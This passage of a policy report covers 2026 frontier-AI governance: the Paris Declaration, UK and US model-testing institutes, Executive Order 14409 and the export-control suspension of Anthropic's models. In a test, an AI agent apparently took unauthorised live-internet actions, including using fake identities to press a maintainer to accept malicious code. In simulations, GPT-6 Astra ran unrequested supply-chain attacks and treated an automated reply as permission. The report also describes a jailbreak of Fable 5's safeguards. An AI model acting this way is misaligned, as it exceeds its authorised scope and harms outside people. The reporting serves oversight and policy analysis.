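Nine governments and nine companies signed a new statement on 9 November, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). France, Japan and the UK, which had not joined the September call, signed this one, along with Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face, the victim of the July breach. The US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

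The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It would cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI. They also committed to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities", under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. This is the clearest role governments have jointly sought in deciding what counts as safe. A lenient government could still comply by recognising a standard that developers had written.

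The companies promised less on inspection. They agreed to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and consistent with existing practices and arrangements. A developer that already admits evaluators on its own terms would probably not have to change anything. The companies also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, which could at least help outsiders compare developers' results.

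The declaration is more specific about stopping a model. Developers committed to have mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, "including during training and internal use", which covers the kind of research model that caused the Hugging Face breach. But the declaration does not set a threshold at which developers must shut a model down, and it gives no government the power to order a shutdown.

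Governments also recognised that the law should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders. A developer might then have to pay for harm it had already caused. The signatories committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems for incidents, but did not specify what a company must report or how soon. They only recognised the value of classifying incidents in the same way and exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Governments made a more specific commitment to offer confidential channels through which employees could raise concerns without retaliation.

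Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, said in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that he had nothing against the declaration's content, but that without regulators to follow up, "it will never work". The qualified wording of the developers' own commitments supports his view, because even a determined regulator would struggle to show that a company had failed to do something "where appropriate".

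### American opposition and the developers' reply

The US government had opposed new international oversight before the September call. A White House official said Washington would press members of the G20, a group of large economies, not to establish new AI oversight bodies (Stan's *US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (2026)). At their meeting in North Carolina on 1 and 2 September, G20 ministers agreed on principles for emerging technologies, intended to speed up innovation, investment and growth (IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026)). They also warned against overly strict rules, according to the Thai news site RYT9's *G20 เห็นพ้องหลักการส่งเสริมนวัตกรรม AI*. Less than three weeks later, the leaders of Australia, Canada and Germany, all G20 members, still signed the call to explore an international institution.

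In Shenzhen in November, Trump said the US opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reported. His administration does sign joint declarations on other parts of AI policy. Days earlier, it had agreed with nine partners, including the UK and Japan, to protect AI supply chains from theft, smuggling and economic coercion.

Some developers now want more government oversight than governments have jointly asked for. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that Congress require risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators inside AI companies. He also suggested letting the government block training or releases, according to an Axios article republished by Ya Libnan as *AI leaders beg* (2026). The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on AI capabilities, under which developers would have to prove their safeguards before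 crossing the next threshold. Neither the September call nor the Paris Declaration includes a request for government power to stop a model.

David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that large developers could absorb the fixed costs, while makers of small specialised models could not. This is a good objection to imposing the same duties on every model, but a weaker one to rules that cover only frontier models, which most companies cannot afford to train. Safety advocates add that small models can be dangerous too, especially if users can download them and remove their safeguards.

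Also on 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI. He wants G20 leaders to agree on it at their Manchester meeting, which IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* dates to 27 and 28 November 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out his four principles: humans can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts can check how developers manage those risks; and AI benefits the public. The UK AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026.

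Burnham's proposal would give outside experts a role, but it does not yet specify what they could see or what would follow if they found a problem. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, endorsed Burnham's call for a global pact, but American support looks much less likely. Trump posted in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Because the G20 works by consensus, the US could block or weaken the compact. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham acknowledged the world could not wait until November 2027 to act.

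### From Seoul's thresholds to law

A non-binding statement can still affect what governments do later. Officials in different countries can adopt its definitions, such as the description of frontier AI that governments agreed on at Bletchley. A statement can also give political backing to new institutions, as one did at Seoul, where governments agreed to link their testing institutes. Legislators can borrow its ideas or wording.

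Two plans for thresholds came out of Seoul, which makes it a useful test of that last effect. The ministers' plan to identify shared thresholds achieved little. More than two years later, the signatories of the September call still referred to "capability thresholds" without specifying them.

The companies' plan, in which each developer sets its own thresholds, had more success. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls on developers to define levels of risk, decide which are acceptable, and use that judgment to determine whether to proceed. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed that September, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes their thresholds for catastrophic risk. California did not adopt the Seoul promise to halt when safeguards are inadequate, but a developer that puts such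 a promise in its framework is legally bound by it while it remains there.

These rules resemble the Seoul commitments, but legislators could have taken the idea directly from Anthropic and OpenAI, which had published frameworks before the summit. California's legislature described such frameworks as an established voluntary practice among major developers. The summit probably helped by extending the practice to more companies and making it harder for them to object when legislators required something similar. Legislators seem to have found it easier to adopt a procedure that developers had already accepted than to set the thresholds themselves.

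## How do government institutes test models they have no right to inspect?

Since 2023, several governments have hired technical staff to test frontier models. The institutes with the best access are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. Both depend on agreements with developers, because neither has a legal right to inspect a model.

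Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI as prime minister in 2023, said companies "can't be left to mark their own homework", in an interview quoted in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). AISI can check some of their work, but the companies decide what to submit for testing.

### Access by agreement

AISI was testing models before release by early 2024. That August, its American counterpart, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to new models before and after release. The memoranda had no legal force, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024). The American institute also planned to work with AISI on feedback to the companies. In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed the American institute CAISI and directed it towards national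 security and foreign AI systems. The approach remained voluntary, according to Capacity's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'*.

On 5 May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements cover evaluation before release, assessment afterwards, and research on capabilities and security, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI had already carried out more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the agreements as a sharp change for an administration that had prioritised rapid innovation.

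Testers can see much more than customers can. According to CyberScoop, in 2025 OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, models without guardrails, internal policy guidance and its safety-monitoring models. Anthropic gave researchers from both governments access to its Claude models at different stages of development. When AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in 2026, it could read the model's full chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts.

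The agreements don't appear to guarantee testers a fixed amount of time. AISI worked with OpenAI on safeguards for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent from May to August 2025, but in April 2026 it published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced the model, The Star reported. AISI was the only government body outside the US with access to Mythos.

AISI publishes many of its results, including some that embarrass developers. CAISI may now publish less. *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* (Miller, 2026) reports that the US National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop releasing reports on its evaluations of advanced models. The article comes from a small investment news site, so it warrants some caution. If it is right, the instruction still seems to allow reports on foreign models. In July, AISI published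 a joint assessment with CAISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which trailed the leading American models in cyber capability.

An institute can test an open-weight model without permission, because anyone can download it. But the most capable models are usually closed. AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A government that tested only what it could download would learn about a dangerous capability months after it first appeared.

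AISI shares its findings with developers so that they can strengthen safeguards before wider release, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*. The institute doesn't approve or ban models, and developers don't have to act on its findings. They have reason to listen, though, because expert testing might save them from an embarrassing failure.

### The test that reached real people

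In July 2026, AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model can practise attacks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, describes 122 runs with seven models. AISI let the models use the open internet so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous activity.

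AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions that models took on the live internet, across ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. Most came from a sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent, which tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledged that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow".

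These figures are weak evidence of how often models behave this way in ordinary use, partly because AISI's own mistakes contributed to the behaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear solvable only by going beyond the intended limits. OpenAI noted in its own account that nobody had told the agents which uses of the internet were allowed. But faulty instructions don't explain every case, because a model sometimes behaved this way even when it had what it needed to solve the task properly. AISI could not establish whether the models understood that they were dealing with real people.

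AISI also had no dedicated monitoring of the tests. The behaviour began on 25 July, and general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic on 28 July. Staff then stopped the tests within an hour. OpenAI had made a similar mistake before the Hugging Face breach. Moving dangerous tests from a company to a government does not by itself make them safer, so a legal right to inspect models would need to come with rules for the inspectors.

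AISI informed GitHub, which hosts the open-source project, and contacted other people affected. It promised tighter internet controls, live monitoring and a review of past tests, and planned an independent review by METR. It published an update on its security changes on 1 October and an analysis of Mythos 5's behaviour on 23 October. AISI presented these steps as its own decision, and it had no power to make Anthropic or OpenAI change their models.

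### A second opinion on GPT-6 Astra

AISI used the incident to design a new test, which it ran on GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released the model. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) measured whether the model would attack outside software projects to complete an unrelated task. A supply-chain attack reaches a target through software the target uses.

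The researchers had an AI model write 100 scenarios and ran each one five times. In a typical scenario, Astra faced a difficult cybersecurity challenge with a defined target. It received a summary of earlier attempts, all of which had failed, and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Another AI model, usually Anthropic's Opus 5, simulated the internet, including the websites, tools and people that Astra dealt with. AISI again switched off the cyber classifiers.

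Astra carried out an unrequested supply-chain attack in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios. The true rates under these conditions could be higher, because some runs ended while the model was stuck on an early step.

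Astra took unauthorised action much less often when its instructions were clearer. In the ten scenarios that had most often led to attacks in early testing, it took unauthorised action against outside targets in 26 of 50 runs. This fell to 4 of 49 when the researchers added to the instructions that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission in 82% of runs and always received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It treated that reply as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automated.

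The test's main weakness is that Astra may have noticed that the environment was simulated. Souly and colleagues think this may explain some of the attacks, though they still find the behaviour concerning. They also told the model that wrote the scenarios which situations were likely to bring out the behaviour. The 29.2% therefore does not estimate how often Astra would attack somebody in normal use. The comparison between models is more informative, since Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on the same kind of task.

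OpenAI's own tests, including its simulation of the July breach, ranked the two models in the opposite order. OpenAI reported in its launch announcement that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. As Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* noted, the announcement left out the independent findings, although the accompanying system card described them.

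Both sets of results could be right. OpenAI based its simulation on its own breach, while AISI based its simulation on a different incident, and a model can behave well in one situation and badly in another. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". This is a good reason to have testers who choose their own scenarios.

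OpenAI knew of AISI's findings when it released Astra on 3 September. It switched on the model's cyber classifiers and added new monitoring for unauthorised behaviour. AISI had no power to delay the release, and it published its full report on 28 September.

In December, AISI published another test relevant to OpenAI's decision to rate Astra's cyber capability Critical. Irregular had seen no successful attack on a fully hardened target. AISI built a simulated company network with strong protections and no way in left on purpose. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

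This gives OpenAI's rating some outside support, but the network was easier to attack than a well-defended real one. It had no human security team, one important Windows protection was off, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded by urging organisations that might be attacked to revisit their risk assessments. AISI could not require anything of OpenAI.

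### How AISI lost access, and got it back

Developers can withdraw their cooperation, and their home government can ask them to. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reported that when the department relented weeks later, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to US-based organisations that the government had approved. But AISI was running Mythos 5 by 25 July, so that restriction cannot have kept the institute out for long.

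On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time the company had left AISI out of testing before a release. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the US had access to the model, and stressed that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

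On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico then reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold their newest models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official said this was because "they're American companies", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report Business Standard republished as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

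The American official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". That seems to conflict with AISI's early access to Astra, unless the US had finished its own review first. The reports that quote officials describe a request and mention no legal order, though some news outlets called the policy a ban. British ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely. In its public statement, the government said only that AISI continued to work closely with the US and the companies.

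The White House reversed its position after lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to a Telegraph report cited in LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. On 12 October, Narayan confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not list them all. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes him acknowledging that a country relying on other people's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". AISI's December test of GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that access has continued since.

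The interruption lasted about six weeks, if it began with Mythos 5.1. It didn't require new legislation or, as far as the reports show, any breach of an agreement.

### What other institutes can offer

AISI belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes from several countries. Its members ran a joint exercise on testing AI agents in 2025 and met in Seoul in July 2026 to work on good evaluation practice. AISI also has separate partnerships, including with Australia's institute and the German government. Its closest partnership, with the US, began in April 2024 and led to joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 later that year.

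The network can help a new institute avoid developing every test from scratch, and common methods make results easier to compare. But members have no right to use each other's access to models. The American request in September applied to partners generally, so institutes elsewhere could not have supplied AISI with the missing models.

### Should Parliament give testers legal powers?

In August, before the interruption, Narayan defended the voluntary system by pointing to its results. He said Britain was the only country outside the US with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. ITPro's *Reports* says he would consider regulation if it became a better way to protect the public, but did not want to obsess "only with the mechanism".

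Narayan took a firmer tone in his 12 October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). He recalled that early laws protecting child workers achieved little until Britain created a factory inspectorate in 1833, and he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The comparison is awkward for his own policy because the factory inspectors had a legal right to enter mills, while AISI needs developers' consent to inspect their models.

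The measures announced that day were tentative. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says the government will "explore" strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was then before the House of Lords, and the wider rules around it. The aim is to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities from AI-related risks, including systems that evade human oversight. The government will also look at how to identify and report near misses. Infosecurity Magazine reported more definitely that the bill would be amended.

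Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, criticised the plans in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* because they gave regulators no new power, set no timetable and required nothing of developers. She added that incident reporting might apply only to the operators of essential services, the likely victims, and not to AI companies. She was right about the published text, under which a hospital could have to report an attack by an AI agent while the agent's developer had no equivalent duty.

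The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the government announced another £120 million for AISI on 24 October. AISI's July incident shows that it needed to spend more on containment. The new money could also pay for more staff and better tests, but it cannot buy access that a developer refuses to give.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill. Alex Sobel MP introduced a private member's bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to ban artificial superintelligence and monitor the resources that could help create it (Mondaq, *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, 2026). Private members' bills seldom pass without government support.

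The most detailed proposal came in November from the House of Commons committee that covers business and science. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, according to Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, AISI would supply technical evidence, and a new regulator would enforce the rules. The regulator could require independent checks of safety claims, pause dangerous training or testing, and block or suspend a model's use. Developers would also have to give independent evaluators meaningful access and report incidents.

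The strongest reason to keep access voluntary is the depth of cooperation it has produced. OpenAI let AISI see prototypes, monitoring models and internal guidance that legislators might not have thought to demand. A company that expects an inspector to block its product has an incentive to hand over only what the law requires. The committee's plan for a separate regulator would reduce this problem, because AISI could remain an adviser, but developers would still know that AISI's evidence could reach the regulator.

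The argument for legal powers is that without them, an institute can test models only while others choose to cooperate. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that "a narrow few" increasingly decide who may use frontier models, on national security grounds and on terms that outsiders cannot see. An institute that relies on developers' goodwill may also hesitate to publish unfavourable findings. AISI's reports on Mythos 5 and Astra are evidence against this so far, although Anthropic left AISI out of testing Mythos 5.1 only weeks after the first of those reports. The known explanation is American policy, but an institute with no right of access cannot easily rule out that a developer excluded it because of its findings.

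AISI can itself be hard to hold to account. In a letter of 7 September, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that its request to meet the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. New powers would make such delays harder to excuse.

A British law would also have limited reach abroad. Parliament could make testing a condition of offering a model in the UK. Such a law would have given AISI a claim to examine Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Sol before British customers used them. If the US government still objected, the developer would have had to keep the model out of Britain or defy it. Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations, so a condition on British sales would not have covered it. For models like that, Britain would still need an agreement with the US. The Commons committee wants ministers to publish, within three months, their objectives for the UK's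 G20 presidency, including cooperation on access to models.

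## How has the US federal government reviewed and stopped models?

The US federal government first required developers to report on their frontier models under Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The requirement covered any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which was more than any known model had used at the time. The company had to tell the Commerce Department about its training plans, its protections for the model's weights, and its red-team test results. The order did not let Commerce run its own tests or delay a release. In September 2024, Commerce proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finalised the rule when President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

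### Executive Order 14409

For the next 16 months the government relied on voluntary arrangements, such as CAISI's agreements with developers. Trump then signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. He had called off an earlier signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Most of the White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, concerns defending computer systems. Its third section, on new models, gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good models are at advanced cyber tasks. The agencies also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive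 systems, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the two sides choose together. The period ends when those first outside organisations get the model, which is earlier than the public release that news reports often describe as the end point. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer could offer a week and still be within the framework.

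This order gives the government more control over measurement than Biden's did. Under Biden's order, Commerce read the results of tests that developers had run on their own models, whereas the NSA now sets its own threshold and can compare models from different companies on the same tests. But the new order covers only cyber capabilities, so the ability to help somebody make a biological weapon would not qualify a model for review. It gives officials no right to inspect a model whose developer declines to take part, and it does not specify what should happen if they find a model dangerous.

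The section ends by stating that it does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Officials therefore can't use this section as their legal authority for a licensing system, but it doesn't bar the government from blocking releases. Another clause preserves the powers agencies have under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to demand that Anthropic get a licence.

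### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. The safety of the public release therefore depended on Fable 5's safeguards, because anyone who got past all of them would have something close to Mythos 5.

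Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also sells its models, found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. A US company then took concerns about a bypass to senior officials, according to public reports cited in a law firm's analysis, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

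At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required the company to obtain a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The letter did not specify the government's concern in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic switched off both models for every customer and kept its other models running.

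In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic then restored access to the model for a group of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not exempt anyone from the requirement for Fable 5, the model that ordinary customers used.

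On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. It had been on sale for three days before going offline for nearly three weeks. The German broadcaster DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick added that Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to meet its commitments.

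These conditions give the government influence over future models. They are also vague enough that Anthropic would find it hard to prove compliance. A duty to address security risks "proactively" has no obvious point at which a company has done enough, and Commerce would decide whether Anthropic had met it.

Anthropic published a longer set of commitments the same day. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it promised to give government testers early access to both the model and its safeguards, and to provide staff to work alongside them. It also promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks (techniques for getting round a model's safeguards) and to supply computing power for government research. The commitments go further than Executive Order 14409, which covers only cyber capabilities and does not mention access to safeguards. The company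 said they partly continued existing work, so it is unclear how much of this resulted from the suspension.

### Why a rule about foreigners took the models from everyone

No federal law gives officials a general power to withdraw unsafe AI models. The Commerce Department instead used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it require licences to export "dual-use" goods, software and technology, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. Wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison.

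If a company in California shows controlled technology to an Indian engineer in its own office, US law treats this as an export to India, known as a "deemed export". The usual rules exempt permanent residents, but a company may still need licences for many of its foreign staff and visitors.

Commerce normally controls a technology by publishing a rule that applies to every exporter. It can also tell a single company that a particular export needs a licence by sending it an "is-informed" letter, which is private and can take effect at once. Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before issuing a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

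In Anthropic's case, Commerce treated remote use of a model as an export. Fable 5 runs in a data centre, and customers receive its answers, not a copy of the model. Under the letter, Anthropic still needed a licence before a foreign national could use the model remotely.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately, leaving no time to build an identity check. Blocking users abroad would not have been enough, because a Canadian working in Ohio looks the same online as an American colleague. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls to identify their users.

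The letter therefore shut the models down only because Anthropic did not know its customers' nationalities. A developer that verified nationality could keep selling a dangerous model to Americans. An export control is also poorly suited to risks inside a company. American staff could have kept using both models under the June letter, so a similar letter to OpenAI would not necessarily have prevented the breach at Hugging Face.

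### Was the letter lawful?

Commerce appears to have acted without an interagency review. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, later claimed that the controls came within two hours of Anthropic's refusal to pull back a model, which would have left little time for a review. Commerce did not officially publish the letter. Just Security objected that private, one-off directives leave the industry and the public uninformed about the threat.

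According to Mayer Brown, the letter cited two legal grounds. One was a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. That section lets Commerce impose a control by informing a single company, but it also provides for an interagency process to identify the technologies, with public notice and a chance to comment. If Commerce skipped that process, its use of this power is open to challenge.

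The other ground was a regulation against exports that might end up with foreign military intelligence services. Mayer Brown thought the facts gave this ground some support, because the models reportedly had offensive capabilities that such services would want. But the regulation concerns particular countries, including China and Russia, and using it to restrict all foreigners, whatever their country or purpose, had no precedent.

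Both grounds also depend on export law covering AI models. Commerce had tried to control model weights through a January 2025 rule that the Trump administration chose not to enforce, but treating the model itself as controlled technology was new. The law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify that item.

Remote access may be the most serious difficulty. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce said that letting a foreigner use software over the internet is not an export if the person receives no technology or source code. Companies have relied on those opinions ever since, and the department still has them on its website. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce power over remote access. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that legislators thought Commerce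 did not already have that power.

Legion LegalTech, a customer that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, soon sued to strike down the letter, arguing partly that it exceeded the government's authority. That argument matters more because the 2018 act exempts export decisions from most of the ordinary rules for challenging federal agencies in court. The government then withdrew the controls, which may have left the court with little to decide. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, so the letter's legality remained doubtful even though it had achieved its purpose.

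If Commerce's reading of the law is right, the department could regulate much more than Anthropic's models. Any American company that sells AI over the internet, or has foreign staff working on it, might need licences. Mayer Brown also offers a narrower reading, that Commerce was concerned only about these models' offensive abilities. The firm suggested that once officials knew which technical features worried them, they could publish a control that applied to all developers. They could do this through a temporary category that export rules already provide for new technologies.

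### How dangerous was the bypass?

Administration officials cited both the bypass and Anthropic's conduct to justify the letter. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the weakness, which had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Michael gave a similar account in October, saying the government had learned that a model was jailbroken and that Anthropic refused to pull it back (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

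Anthropic's timeline does not mention such a refusal. Both accounts could be true, because officials could have made the request by phone before sending a letter with few details. If the government's account is right, Anthropic had a chance to avoid the order by withdrawing the model voluntarily.

Anthropic argued that the bypass was minor. It had set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. In its view, the Amazon researchers had obtained routine defensive work that was blocked only as a precaution, and had not reached the abilities that made Mythos 5 special.

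To support this, Anthropic said that several less capable models could find the same flaws that Fable 5 had found. It also said that all eight other models it tested could write the same demonstration code, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, keeping Fable 5 from foreigners did little to deny them this ability.

The comparison is good evidence of what the researchers extracted, but less so of what else the same method could have extracted. On 12 June the government knew that someone had bypassed some of the safeguards on an exceptionally capable model within three days of its release, but it could not yet know what else the technique could do. Because a suspension could be lifted and the harm from a successful attack on a hospital or a power grid might be irreversible, there was a reasonable case for acting before the evidence was complete.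 That does not explain why the suspension of Fable 5 had to last until 30 June, and the government did not publish a technical assessment to support it.

Anthropic also wrote that CAISI researchers had tested Fable 5's safeguards from before and after the suspension and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is the company's summary of CAISI's view. If it is accurate, the government's testers thought well of the safeguards whose weakness had prompted the order.

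Anthropic trained a new classifier with the government's help to get Fable 5 back online. Anthropic said the classifier blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time, while CyberScoop reported 99.9%. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. This made the product less useful for some customers in order to guard against a technique that, according to Anthropic, had not enabled anything dangerous.

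Anthropic acknowledged that neither developers nor governments had an agreed standard for deciding when a jailbreak is serious. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting one that would score each jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, already offer
- how many different offensive tasks it works for
- how little effort and skill an attacker needs to use it
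- how easily somebody could find out about it

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. The government might have scored it differently, but a shared scale would have shown where they disagreed. The draft does not specify what score, if any, should lead a government to take a model offline.

Just Security noted that Anthropic's history with the government had led to speculation that the government was targeting the company. In February Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, report that this followed a dispute over Anthropic's refusal to allow its models to be used in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. They also report that in Anthropic's lawsuits,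 one court permanently struck down a key designation, partly on constitutional grounds, but an appeals court let another stand. The reported bypass gave officials a genuine reason to act, and the history doesn't prove that they had another. But the government had published no threshold, so no one could check whether it would have treated a rival the same way.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

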